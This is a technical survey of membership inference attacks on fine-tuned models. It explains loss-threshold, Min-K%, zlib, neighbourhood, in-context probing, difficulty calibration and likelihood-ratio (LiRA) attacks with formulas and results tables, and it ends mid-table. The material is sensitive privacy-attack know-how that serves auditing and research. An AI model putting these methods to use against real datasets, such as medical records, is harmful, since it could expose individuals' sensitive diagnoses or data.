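# Membership inference against fine-tuned neural networks: loss, gradient and reference-model signals compared

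## What membership inference asks and how attacks are scored

A membership inference attack scores how likely it is that a given example was in a machine-learning model's training data. The attacker already has the example, such as a discharge note or a photograph. Attacks can work because models tend to be slightly more confident on their training examples than on new examples of the same kind.

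Many organisations that need a specialised model fine-tune a base model. They take a network that has already been trained on a huge general collection of text or images and continue training it on a smaller set of their own. The resulting model is the target model, which the attacker examines. Examples in the fine-tuning set are called members, and all other examples are non-members. An attacker can look for evidence that an example is a member in the target's loss on it (the negative log of the probability the target gives to the correct label or token), in the gradient of that loss (how the loss would change if the model's parameters moved a little), or in a comparison with reference models, which show what score the example would get if it were not a member.

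### The membership game

Researchers define a successful attack through a game. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) set out the version that most later work follows, and *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to fine-tuning. A challenger fine-tunes a base model on a dataset, then tosses a coin to decide whether to pick an example from that dataset or from a held-out set. The attacker receives the example, queries the model and guesses which set it came from. In practice, experimenters usually toss a coin for each example before training to decide whether it goes into the fine-tuning set, so one training run supplies thousands of rounds. An attacker who never looks at the model wins half the rounds on average, so any success beyond that has to come from the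 model.

The harm a successful attack can do depends on the dataset. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, point out that revealing membership may be harmless when a model's training data came from the general population. But if a model predicts from blood tests how well cancer immunotherapy will work, membership reveals a cancer diagnosis, because everyone in the training data has cancer. Removing names from the records does not remove this risk. *De-identification is not enough* reports a successful attack on a classifier that had learned diagnosis codes from de-identified clinical notes.

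Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* that the threat is overstated. An attacker, they say, can be certain of a person's confidential attributes only if the training data cover a whole population, because otherwise someone else might match the details the attacker knows. But if the data do cover everyone, the attacker already knows that the person is a member. This is a good argument against the threat of inferring a particular salary or diagnosis from a mixed dataset, but it is weaker for the cancer model. The same review accepts that disclosing membership in, for example, an addiction-treatment dataset can itself violate privacy.

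Auditors use these attacks to measure what a model retains. If an attack beats chance under fair conditions, the model has retained something about individual examples, whether or not anyone could do harm with it. Carlini and colleagues call membership inference by far the most common way to audit a model, because it requires no change to the training process. In *Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records*, cancer researchers attacked a deliberately simple model of their own, an overfit classifier of oncologists' notes, to show that a model trained on protected records can leak them. Slides from the secretariat of the European Data Protection Board in 2025 list resistance to membership inference among the things to test when a developer claims that a model is anonymous. Auditors can also use attacks to probe differential privacy, a mathematical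 limit on how much any one example can change the trained model.

### What the attacker can see

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the base model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes those weights and trains a small correction to them. In a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, LoRA replaces W with W + BA and trains only the two thin matrices B and A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W and a correction of rank 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA is popular largely because this saves memory. With either method, an attacker faces a model that assigns probabilities to outputs, so the scoring below applies to both.

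Most attacks need at least the model's output probabilities. The attacker submits a text and reads the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word). Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, note that vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, has a setting that returns these probabilities. Lu and colleagues name Gemini and Grok among the commercial services that expose them. An attacker who receives only the generated text has much less information.

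An attacker with access to the weights can also use gradients and internal activations. Researchers call this white-box access, and they use the term black-box access when the attacker sees only outputs. An attacker has white-box access to any model that its developer publishes for download, and *Anonymization* describes this access as typical of models that run on the user's own device.

An attacker may also be able to train models similar to the target, with or without access to the target's weights. This requires data resembling the private fine-tuning set, a good idea of the target's architecture and training recipe, and computing power. The attacker trains these similar models, known as shadow models, and observes how they score examples whose membership the attacker controls. LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack that Carlini and colleagues introduced, depends on shadow models. Jebreel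 and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, allow their attacker 256 of them. Lu and colleagues object that outsiders rarely have suitable data when the fine-tuning set is proprietary. An auditor inside the company does have suitable data, which is one reason an attack can be realistic for auditing even when an outsider is unlikely to be able to carry it out.

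### Error rates and base rates

An attack gives each example a score and flags it as a member if the score is above a threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR across all thresholds. The area under it (AUC) equals the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

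AUC makes attacks easy to compare but obscures how they perform at low FPRs, which matters most. More than half of it comes from the part of the curve where the attack flags over 50% of non-members, which is too many to be useful. Carlini and colleagues use a classifier of small photographs to show how badly averages can mislead. An attack that flagged the images with the lowest loss was right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members. Yet among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack was most confident, only 48% were members, and at an FPR of 0.1% it identified no members. The attack was good at recognising non-members, which made up all of the 1% of images with the highest loss.

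Knolle and colleagues trained 200 target models per medical dataset, each on a random subset of patients, and computed a separate AUC for every record. Attacks looked close to guessing when results were pooled over all records, but in every dataset a small group of patients was highly exposed. In the most striking case, they took an image model pretrained on more than 14 million natural images and fine-tuned it on dermatology photographs, and about one patient in ten then had an AUC of 0.95 or higher.

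Hence the practice of reporting TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 1% or 0.1%. Even that does not tell an attacker how far to trust an accusation. For that one needs precision, the share of flagged examples that really are members, and precision depends on how common members are among the candidates. If p is that share,

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

Take 10,000 candidates of whom 1% are members, which makes 100 members and 9,900 non-members, and an attack with a TPR of 20%. It flags 20 members. At an FPR of 1% it also flags 99 non-members, so its precision is 20/119, or 17%. Five accusations in six are false. If the attack could keep the same TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, it would flag about ten non-members and its precision would be about 67%. (A real attack usually loses some members when the threshold tightens.) The same error rates look far better when members are common:

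| Members among candidates | Precision at 1% FPR | Precision at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 69% | 96% |
| 1% | 17% | 67% |

Most experiments use the even mix in the top row. Jebreel and colleagues think even 10% members is generous to the attacker, and they require a precision of at least 95% to call an attack reliable. With 1% members and a TPR of 20%, an attack would need an FPR of about 0.01% to reach that precision, or one false alarm among the 9,900 non-members.

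Rates that low are hard to measure. In a test set with 512 non-members, one false alarm is already an FPR of 0.2%, so a threshold can stay at or below 0.1% only by flagging no non-members. Zero false alarms out of 512 is also weak evidence of a low rate, since a true rate of nearly 0.6% would still give that result one time in twenty. With 10,000 non-members, an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to ten false alarms, which is enough for a rough estimate, consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%.

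Benchmarks usually set the attack threshold using the target's scores on known members and non-members, information no outsider has. When Jebreel and Sánchez set thresholds on shadow models instead, the actual FPR differed from the intended one, and precision often fell well below the near-perfect figures of earlier evaluations.

### Why members and non-members must match

All of these numbers are valid only if members and non-members come from the same distribution. If the two groups differ in anything besides membership, an attack can score well by detecting that difference, even if the model has retained nothing about the members.

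This has happened often. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark for language models, uses Wikipedia pages from before 2017 as members and pages from after the start of 2023 as non-members. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) trained a classifier only on the words in the pages. It identified 94.7% of members at an FPR of 5% without querying any language model, while the best published attack, which did query one, identified 43.2%. On all eight datasets they examined, they beat the published attacks without querying a model.

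Making members and non-members similar on average does not solve the problem, because at a low FPR only the most distinctive examples count. LAION-MI, a benchmark of captioned images, uses non-members whose captions were hard to tell from those of members. Das and colleagues still caught 8.9% of members at 1% FPR by looking for telltale features in the captions, while the best real attack caught 2.5%. *FiMMIA* (2025) checked several recent text and image benchmarks by AUC and found severe shifts in most of them, but little shift in LAION-MI. The two results are compatible because AUC averages over all FPRs, so it can look fine even when a few members are easy to identify.

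The owner of the data can easily fix this for a fine-tuned model by shuffling the dataset, fine-tuning on one half and keeping the other half as non-members. An outsider who suspects that a company used a particular document cannot do this. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that without properly sampled non-members, nobody can know an attack's FPR, however good the attack is. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) partly addresses this by running the same procedure against a model trained on none of the data and counting only the accuracy above that baseline.

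### From pretraining data to fine-tuning data

Careless splits between members and non-members made attacks on pretrained language models look stronger than they were. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five attacks on the Pythia models, whose training data are public. They took members from the training portion and non-members from the test portion of the same collection. Except on computer code, every AUC stayed below 0.6. When they replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles written in August 2023 or later, the AUC of the reference-model attack on the largest model rose from 0.58 to 0.80.

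Even that split was flawed, because Duan and colleagues removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data but did not filter the members in the same way, which made the two groups slightly different. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test by using the random order of the training data. It takes an intermediate checkpoint and treats the data the model has already been trained on as members and the data that comes later as non-members. On Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, six attacks scored AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, none significantly better than chance.

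Pretrained models do carry a real but faint membership signal, which attacks using less compute had missed. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) pretrained more than 4,000 small language models to run LiRA at full strength, with 128 reference models for each attack. The attacks reached AUCs from 0.55 to 0.70 against target models trained for one pass over an amount of data suited to their size.

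Duan and colleagues attributed the faint signal to enormous datasets, training that passes over each text about once, and the amount of wording that members and non-members share. Fine-tuning reverses the first two conditions because its datasets are small, which gives each example more influence, and the model usually sees each example several times. Hayes and colleagues isolated the effect of repetition by training the same model either once on a full dataset or twice on half of it, with equal total training. AUC was 0.62 with one pass and 0.74 with two. In another model, it rose from 0.57 after one pass to 0.80 after ten. Detection at very low FPRs did not improve with AUC and in some cases got worse, so repetition does not necessarily let an attacker identify members with confidence.

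Attacks on fine-tuned language models do much better than attacks on pretraining data. Over eleven datasets, Chen and colleagues' attack averaged an AUC of 0.839 and identified 14.6% of members at 1% FPR. In a pool with 1% members, that is a precision of only about 13%. *JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) attacked fine-tuned diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, and reached mean AUCs of 0.90 and 0.94 on two models. Without the base model for comparison, the mean AUCs fell to 0.61 and 0.64. Part of the attacker's advantage against a fine-tuned model therefore comes from having a copy of the model from before it was trained on the private data.

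Fine-tuning does not guarantee a leak. Jebreel and Sánchez found that image classifiers built on a pretrained network leaked less than classifiers trained from scratch, which shows that leakage depends on the starting point as well as the size of the private dataset. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested a model fine-tuned on hospital records, using 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. The loss gave an AUC of only 0.54, and at 1% FPR the attack identified 1.46% of members, compared with 1% for guessing.

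## The loss of a single example

The simplest membership inference attack needs only one query. The attacker computes the target model's loss on an example and flags the example as a member if the loss is below a threshold. Jebreel and Sánchez, summarizing earlier work, call this loss the strongest single predictor of membership.

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) sets the threshold at the model's average training loss, which developers often publish. In tests on image classifiers with equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack caught more than 99% of members on all three datasets, but its precision ranged from 50.5% on handwritten digits to 87.4% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Even at 87.4% precision, the attack flagged about one non-member in seven.

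### The link to overfitting

A model overfits when its loss on its training data is much lower than its loss on new data from the same source. The difference between the two averages is called the generalisation gap. Yeom and colleagues proved that this gap gives an attacker an advantage, using an attacker who makes a weighted random choice instead of applying a threshold. Suppose the loss never exceeds some number B, and the attacker calls an example a non-member with probability loss/B. The attacker then flags a share 1 − (average training loss)/B of members and a share 1 − (average test loss)/B of non-members. Subtracting gives

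TPR − FPR = (average test loss − average training loss) / B.

In the simplest case, the loss is 0 for a correct classification and 1 for a wrong one. B is then 1, and the attacker flags every example that the model classifies correctly. The photograph classifier that Carlini and colleagues attacked was right on 100% of its training images and 92% of new ones. This rule would flag every member and 92% of non-members, so on an even mix it would be right 54% of the time. A threshold on the actual loss did better, at 60%, because the loss also reflects how confident the model was.

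A similar result holds for the threshold attack, and it does not need a maximum loss. The average of any non-negative quantity equals the area under the curve that shows what share of cases lie above each level t. At a threshold of t, the share of members with a higher loss is 1 − TPR(t), and the share of non-members with a higher loss is 1 − FPR(t). So

average test loss − average training loss = ∫ (TPR(t) − FPR(t)) dt,

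where t runs from zero to infinity. If the gap is positive, some threshold must beat chance. But the gap does not determine which threshold that is, and it may be one that also flags half of the non-members.

A model with a small generalization gap can still leak membership. Yeom and colleagues designed a training procedure that uses a secret key to derive an extra input from each training example and adds it to the training data. The resulting model is nearly as accurate on ordinary inputs as one trained normally, but anyone with the key can test for membership almost perfectly.

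### Why false alarms gather at the lowest losses

The attack's main flaw is that loss depends on an example's difficulty as well as its membership. The invented losses below are for six medical texts, sorted by loss under the target model.

| Text | Member? | Loss under a model not trained on it | Loss under the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment reminder A | No | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Appointment reminder B | Yes | 0.60 | 0.55 |
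| Routine discharge note A | Yes | 1.70 | 1.40 |
| Routine discharge note B | No | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| Rare-disease report A | Yes | 3.20 | 2.30 |
| Rare-disease report B | No | 3.20 | 3.20 |

Training lowered the loss of the rare-disease report that is a member by 0.90, far more than it lowered the loss of any other text. Yet two non-members have a lower loss than this report. Reminder A, a non-member, has the lowest loss of all, so an attacker who sees only the last column must flag it before catching any member. The AUC is 0.56 because members have the lower loss in five of the nine pairs of a member and a non-member. Subtracting the third column from the fourth would separate the groups perfectly, but the attacker does not have the third column.

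Training hardly changes the loss of easy examples, because loss cannot fall below zero and a model predicts a stock phrase well whether or not it trained on that particular copy. Easy members and easy non-members therefore have the lowest losses in nearly equal shares, and a threshold strict enough to flag 1% of non-members flags about 1% of members. Hard examples have more room to improve, so training lowers the loss of hard members and leaves mostly non-members with the highest losses. This raises the AUC, but it helps only an attacker who wants to show that an example was not in the training data.

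Carlini and colleagues found that the loss attack did no better than chance on the photograph classifier at any FPR below 20%. On CIFAR-100 it was right 78% of the time, but its TPR rounded to zero at an FPR of 0.1%. They also trained 1,024 models on random subsets of the photographs and compared each image's loss in models trained on it with its loss in the other models. Some images had a high loss when left out of training but were easy to learn, while others had a fairly low loss when left out and barely improved with training. No single threshold suits both kinds, so LiRA computes a separate likelihood ratio for each example.

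The loss attack also catches few members at low false-positive rates (FPR) when the target is a fine-tuned language model. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on news summaries, tweets and Wikipedia excerpts. At 1% FPR, the attack caught 3.5%, 2.1% and 1.1% of members, respectively. At 0.1% FPR, it caught 0.10% to 0.11%, which is no better than guessing.

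### Corrections that need no reference model

Many attacks estimate how hard an example is and adjust its loss accordingly. The most direct way is to train a reference model or use an existing one, but several scores need less compute and use only the text and the target model's output.

**Compressed length.** The zlib score divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a standard file-compression program:

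zlib score = loss(x) / compressed size of x in bytes.

Repetitive text compresses to very few bytes, so dividing the loss by the compressed size raises its score and makes it look less like a member. This assumes that text which is easy to compress is also easy for the language model to predict. But zlib finds only repeated strings of characters, and a common proverb has few of them, so it compresses poorly even though a language model can complete it easily. The compressed size also grows with the length of the text, so if the loss is an average over tokens, the division makes long texts look more like members.

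**The least likely tokens.** Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed looking only at the tokens that the model found most surprising. They reasoned that an unseen text probably contains a few words to which the model gives very low probability, and that training on a text removes most such surprises. Their score, Min-K%, is

Min-K%(x) = average of log p(x_t | x_<t) over the k% of tokens with the lowest probability,

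where x_t is a token and x_<t is everything before it. A higher score suggests membership. With their preferred setting of k = 20, a text of 100 tokens is scored on its 20 least likely ones. Ignoring the easy tokens reduces the advantage of texts padded with stock phrases. However, a non-member that consists entirely of common phrases has no surprising words and still looks like a member.

Shi and colleagues reported an average AUC of 0.72 for Min-K%, compared with 0.67 for the loss, but on WikiMIA, where the difference in dates between members and non-members can alone give non-members more unfamiliar names. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports a much lower AUC for Min-K%, between 0.50 and 0.58, on pretraining data from Wikipedia, web pages and biomedical papers.

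**Surprise relative to expectation.** Some tokens are improbable because many continuations are possible. After "The patient's name is", any particular name has a low probability. Min-K%++ corrects for this by standardising each token's log probability:

(log p(x_t | x_<t) − μ_t) / σ_t.

Here μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability of a token drawn at random from the model's own predictions at that position. The score is the average of the lowest k% of these normalized values. If μ_t is about −7 where a name comes next, a name with a log probability of −7 gets a normalized value of about zero and no longer counts as surprising. The attacker needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position, which is much more than the loss requires. The correction can also remove part of the membership signal, because when fine-tuning raises the log probability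 of a member's next token, it raises μ_t too.

**Altered copies.** Mattern and colleagues' neighbourhood attack compares a text with slightly altered versions of it:

score = loss(x) − average loss of the altered copies.

A strongly negative score suggests membership. BERT, a model that predicts missing words, generated 100 copies of each text, each with one word replaced. Hiding the original word from BERT would allow replacements that reverse the meaning, such as "bad" for "great" in a film review. Instead, the word stayed in place with random noise added to its internal representation, which led BERT to suggest words of similar meaning.

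The method assumes that a model not trained on the original would assign the copies the same likelihood as the original. On the fine-tuned GPT-2 models, it identified 8.3% of members on news, 7.4% on tweets and 2.3% on Wikipedia at 1% FPR, each at least twice the share identified by the loss. The assumption fails when a replacement is clumsy, because the copies then have a higher loss even if the original is a non-member. It may also fail for non-members written by a language model, which could then look like members. Shi and colleagues note that the same calculation, under the name DetectGPT, is used to tell machine-written text from human writing.

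**Temperature.** ACMIA, which Zare Zade, Qiang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models*, compares the target with a distorted version of itself. It adjusts the target's probabilities with a temperature τ:

p_τ(z) = p(z)^(1/τ) / Σ_v p(v)^(1/τ),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. If three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Zare Zade and colleagues treat the flattened model as a stand-in for one with less training. For τ above 1, their basic score, AC, is the average of log p(x_t) − log p_τ(x_t), counting each distinct token only the first time it appears because repeats are easier to predict. Substituting the formula for p_τ turns each term into

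(1 − 1/τ) log p(x_t) + log Σ_v p(v)^(1/τ).

The second part is larger when the model spreads its probability over many tokens, so the score accounts for positions that are hard to predict, much as Min-K%++ does. One variant, DerivAC, uses the rate at which the log probability changes with temperature. Another, NormAC, applies the Min-K%++ standardisation to the adjusted probabilities.

Zare Zade and colleagues chose the temperature using examples whose membership they already knew, which an outsider could rarely do, but they found that a broad range of temperatures worked and that the best value was similar across models trained on similar data. They tested only pretraining data. On the largest Pythia model, DerivAC identified 54.6% of members at 5% FPR, compared with 43.7% for the loss, but the non-members had been filtered to share little wording with the members, which makes the groups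 easier to tell apart. With a looser filter, on Wikipedia text and a smaller Pythia model, the AUC was 0.545 for AC and 0.513 for the loss.

### In-context probing

Lu and colleagues measure how much a model can still learn from an example. A model that has already trained on a text should gain little from training on it again. To test this, they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on medical questions and answers, then briefly trained it further on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The average loss fell by 0.125 for members and by 0.368 for non-members.

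An attacker who can only query the model cannot train it further. But language models also adapt to examples in their prompt, so Lu and colleagues use a prompt to imitate a training step. Their attack, ICP-MIA, tests a question x with answer y as follows:

1. Query the model with x and record the log-likelihood of y, which is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens.
2. Prepare several "probes", short texts related to the example.
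3. Put each probe in front of x and record the log-likelihood of y again.
4. Subtract each new log-likelihood from the original one and keep the lowest result, which comes from the probe that helped most.
5. Flag the example as a member if this result is close to zero.

Suppose an answer has a log-likelihood of −120, and three probes raise it to −118, −112 and −100. The differences are −2, −8 and −20. The score is the lowest of these, −20, so the example looks like a non-member. If the best probe had raised the log-likelihood only to −117, the score would be −3, which suggests membership.

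The attack can take its probes from similar question-and-answer pairs in a public dataset or make them by altering the candidate answer. The second method, called self-perturbation, either has another language model change 20 words or masks random tokens. Masking works best when it hides roughly 30% to 70% of the answer. When it hides less, the probe reveals so much of the answer that it helps with members and non-members alike, and when it hides more than 80%, the probe helps with neither.

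This depends on the prompt being a good substitute for training. In one test, the improvement from probes had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the improvement from a real training step, so the substitute is useful but rough. The substitute generally worked better on models already trained to follow instructions, and much worse when the probes came from an unrelated dataset.

### Detection on fine-tuned models

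Lu and colleagues compared most of these scores on three datasets: HealthCareMagic (patients' questions with doctors' answers), MedInstruct (medical instructions with responses) and CNN-DM (news articles with summaries). They also tested ReCaLL, an earlier attack that measures how an example's log-likelihood changes when unrelated non-member text precedes it. The table shows the share of members detected at 1% FPR on the instruction-following version of Llama, after two passes of full fine-tuning.

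| Score | HealthCareMagic | MedInstruct | CNN-DM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 4.2% | 26.6% | 8.8% |
| zlib | 3.6% | 9.6% | 5.8% |
| Min-K% | 4.6% | 28.8% | 10.4% |
| Min-K%++ | 3.4% | 9.0% | 11.6% |
| Neighbourhood | 3.2% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| ReCaLL | 2.4% | 13.3% | 19.5% |
| ICP-MIA, public probes | 8.4% | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| ICP-MIA, self-perturbation | 17.2% | 32.6% | 51.8% |

The split between members and non-members looks fair, since a classifier that used only the words in the texts had an AUC close to 0.5. But each test had only 500 members and 500 non-members. An FPR of 1% means five false alarms, which is consistent with a true rate from 0.3% to 2.3%. The advantage of Min-K% over the loss on HealthCareMagic is two texts.

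The plain loss's detection rate varies more between datasets than these uncertainties are likely to explain. It detected 26.6% of members on MedInstruct and 4.2% on HealthCareMagic, and the other two models that Lu and colleagues tested showed a similar difference. The cause is unclear because Lu and colleagues also used a learning rate 20 times higher when fine-tuning on HealthCareMagic. AUC was higher on CNN-DM (0.929) than on MedInstruct (0.907), even though the loss detected three times as many members on MedInstruct.

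Some corrections made detection worse. On MedInstruct, zlib slightly raised the AUC on all three models but cut the share of members detected at a 1% false-positive rate by more than half. Min-K%++ had a lower AUC than Min-K% in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The neighbourhood attack did far worse than in Mattern and colleagues' experiments, perhaps partly because Lu and colleagues made 20 altered copies of each text instead of 100.

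Self-perturbation gave the best result in every column, but its detection rate is uncertain. Lu and colleagues also reported results separately for four language models that rewrote the answers. Across these models, detection ranged from 5.7% to 14.4% on HealthCareMagic, below the 17.2% in their main comparison, and from 34% to 64% on CNN-DM. The attack was also weaker on a Pythia model, which was not trained to follow instructions, with 14.4% detection on CNN-DM.

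ICP-MIA with public probes did worse than the plain loss on two of the three datasets. The probes in the table came from a general-purpose instruction collection, and better-matched probes can help a great deal. On HealthCareMagic, with the base version of Llama, detection rose from 2% with questions about fictitious authors to 18.8% with another set of medical questions and 32% with held-out HealthCareMagic data. An attacker who had such held-out data could also use it to train a reference model.

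## Calibrating the loss with models trained on similar data

Reference models can provide an estimate of how hard each example is, which the loss attack lacks. Models trained on similar data without the example are called its OUT models, and their average loss on the example serves as the estimate. Models trained on data that includes the example are called its IN models.

### Subtracting the difficulty

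Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, proposed subtracting this estimate from any membership score. For the loss, this gives

calibrated score = average loss of the OUT models − loss of the target.

A high score suggests membership. In the earlier table of medical texts, the rare-disease report that was a member would score 3.20 − 2.30 = 0.90, and all three non-members would score zero. Real scores are noisier, because two training runs on similar data never produce quite the same model.

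Watson and colleagues used a single reference model in most of their tests. Calibration raised the AUC from 0.676 to 0.731 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and from 0.542 to 0.648 on a small set of credit records. On CIFAR-100 the AUC fell slightly, from 0.911 to 0.903. Accuracy barely improved on any dataset, and on CIFAR-10 it dropped from 71% to 66%. But at low FPRs on CIFAR-10, the raw loss did no better than guessing, while the calibrated loss identified a group of members with high precision.

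A cruder attack shows how calibration can lower accuracy while making the confident guesses more reliable. One CIFAR-10 classifier is right on 94.6% of its training images and 74.0% of new ones, so an attacker who flags every correctly classified image catches 94.6% of members and wrongly flags 74.0% of non-members. The calibrated rule flags an image only if the target model is right and the reference model is wrong. By Watson and colleagues' analysis, this rule would catch roughly 21% to 23% of members and flag 8% to 12% of non-members. With equal numbers of members and non-members, its accuracy is only about 56%, down from 60%, because it misses every member that both models classify correctly. But a flagged image is now about twice as likely to be a member as a non-member, up from 1.3 times.

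An attacker who has the target's weights can avoid training a reference model from scratch. Watson and colleagues continued training the target on other data until it partly forgot its original examples, then used the result as the reference. On CIFAR-10 this gave an AUC of 0.708, a little over half of the full improvement.

Subtraction also discards useful evidence. A very high loss is good evidence that an example is a non-member, but *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) points out that calibration raises the scores of these non-members, so they overlap more with those of members. In the table of medical texts, the non-member rare-disease report had a loss of 3.20, which the loss attack would never flag. After calibration, its score is zero, the same as the appointment reminder's, and a little randomness in training could raise it above a real member's.

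### Why the gain is greatest at low false-positive rates

A simple model with normal distributions shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that differences in difficulty spread the losses of non-members with a standard deviation of 1, that randomness in training adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that membership lowers an example's loss by 0.5. If s is the standard deviation of a score among non-members, then

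TPR = Φ(0.5/s − z) and AUC = Φ(0.5/(s√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the number of standard deviations that leaves the chosen FPR in the tail, which is 3.09 for 0.1%. For the raw loss, s = √(1² + 0.2²) = 1.02. If the attacker knows the difficulty exactly, only the training noise is left and s = 0.2. The loss of one OUT model contains training noise of its own, so subtracting it gives s = √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28. Averaging K OUT models gives s = 0.2√(1 + 1/K).

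| Score | AUC | TPR at 10% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 0.64 | 21% | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| One OUT model subtracted | 0.89 | 69% | 29% | 9% |
| Average of four OUT models subtracted | 0.94 | 83% | 46% | 20% |
| Exact difficulty subtracted | 0.96 | 89% | 57% | 28% |

Exact calibration multiplies the share of members detected by about 4 at 10% FPR, 17 at 1% and 60 at 0.1%. At 0.1% FPR, an attacker using the raw loss must set the threshold 3.15 below the average loss. Membership lowers the loss by only 0.5, so the attack flags only members that are also exceptionally easy examples, along with exceptionally easy non-members. An attacker who knows each example's difficulty can set the threshold 0.62 below that example's expected loss. A typical member's loss is already 0.5 below it, so a small further drop by chance is enough for the attack to flag it.

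If 1% of the pool were members, the raw loss would have a precision of 4.5% at this threshold. Calibrating with one OUT model would raise the precision to 48%, and exact calibration would raise it to 74%.

Going from one OUT model to exact knowledge triples detection at 0.1% FPR but raises the AUC only from 0.89 to 0.96. Real losses are less regular than in this illustration because membership lowers them more for hard examples than for easy ones.

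### The likelihood-ratio attack

Subtraction treats a drop of 0.5 as equally telling for every example. It is strong evidence if the OUT models' losses on the example have a standard deviation of 0.1, and weak evidence if the standard deviation is 0.5. LiRA takes this spread into account, along with the effect that membership has on each particular example. The full version, called online LiRA, works as follows:

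1. Draw many random subsets of the available data so that each example falls in half of them, and train a shadow model on each subset. Every example then has equal numbers of IN and OUT models.
2. Query each shadow model on the example, read off the probability p of the correct label, and convert it to φ = log(p/(1 − p)).
3. Fit one normal distribution to the φ values from the IN models, with mean μ_in and variance σ²_in, and another to those from the OUT models.
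4. Compute φ for the target and divide its density under the first distribution by its density under the second:

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out).

5. Flag the example if Λ is above a threshold.

If the two distributions are correct, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no other test based on φ catches more members than the ratio test at the same FPR.

The conversion in step 2 makes the normal distributions a plausible fit. Trained classifiers' confidences cluster near 1 and their losses near 0, so neither is bell-shaped. On the new scale, probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9.

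Suppose the target gives two images a probability of 0.99, which is about 4.6 in log-odds. For the first image, the log-odds average 2 across the OUT models, with a standard deviation of 1, and 5 across the IN models, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A value of 4.6 is then about 19 times as likely under the IN distribution as under the OUT distribution. The second image is easy, so the OUT models average 5 and the IN models 5.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio is now about 0.7, so the same confidence counts slightly against membership.

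Fitting a bell curve to the OUT models' confidences also lets the attacker aim for lower FPRs than counting allows. An attacker who counts how many of 256 OUT models are as confident as the target cannot aim for an FPR below 1 in 256, or about 0.4%. A fitted curve extends further into the tail, but its accuracy there depends on how closely the confidences follow a bell curve.

**Offline LiRA.** The online attack has an awkward requirement: the attacker must train IN models on the example in question, so each new batch of candidates means new training. Offline LiRA uses only OUT models, trained once in advance. It scores an example by how unusual the target's confidence would be for a non-member:

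score = 1 − Pr[Z > φ], where Z has mean μ_out and variance σ²_out.

The first image above would score 0.995. The offline score does not account for how members behave, so it does not show when a confidence that is unusual for a non-member is just as unusual for a member.

**Fixed or per-example variance.** A handful of models gives a poor estimate of an example's variance, and the ratio is very sensitive to that estimate in the tails. The attacker can instead estimate one variance for all examples but a separate mean for each. Carlini and colleagues found that this worked better with fewer than 64 shadow models. With 1,024 models, per-example variances were slightly better, catching 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 at 0.1% FPR, compared with 7.9% for a single variance. *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026) proposes a compromise, BaVarIA, which combines each example's few observations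 with a prior estimate of the variance.

Carlini and colleagues built the attack one component at a time on CIFAR-10. The table shows the detection rate after each step, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Components | OUT models only | IN and OUT models |
|---|---|---|
| Raw loss, no shadow models | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Loss corrected for each example's difficulty | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| Plus conversion to log(p/(1 − p)) | 4.7% | 1.9% |
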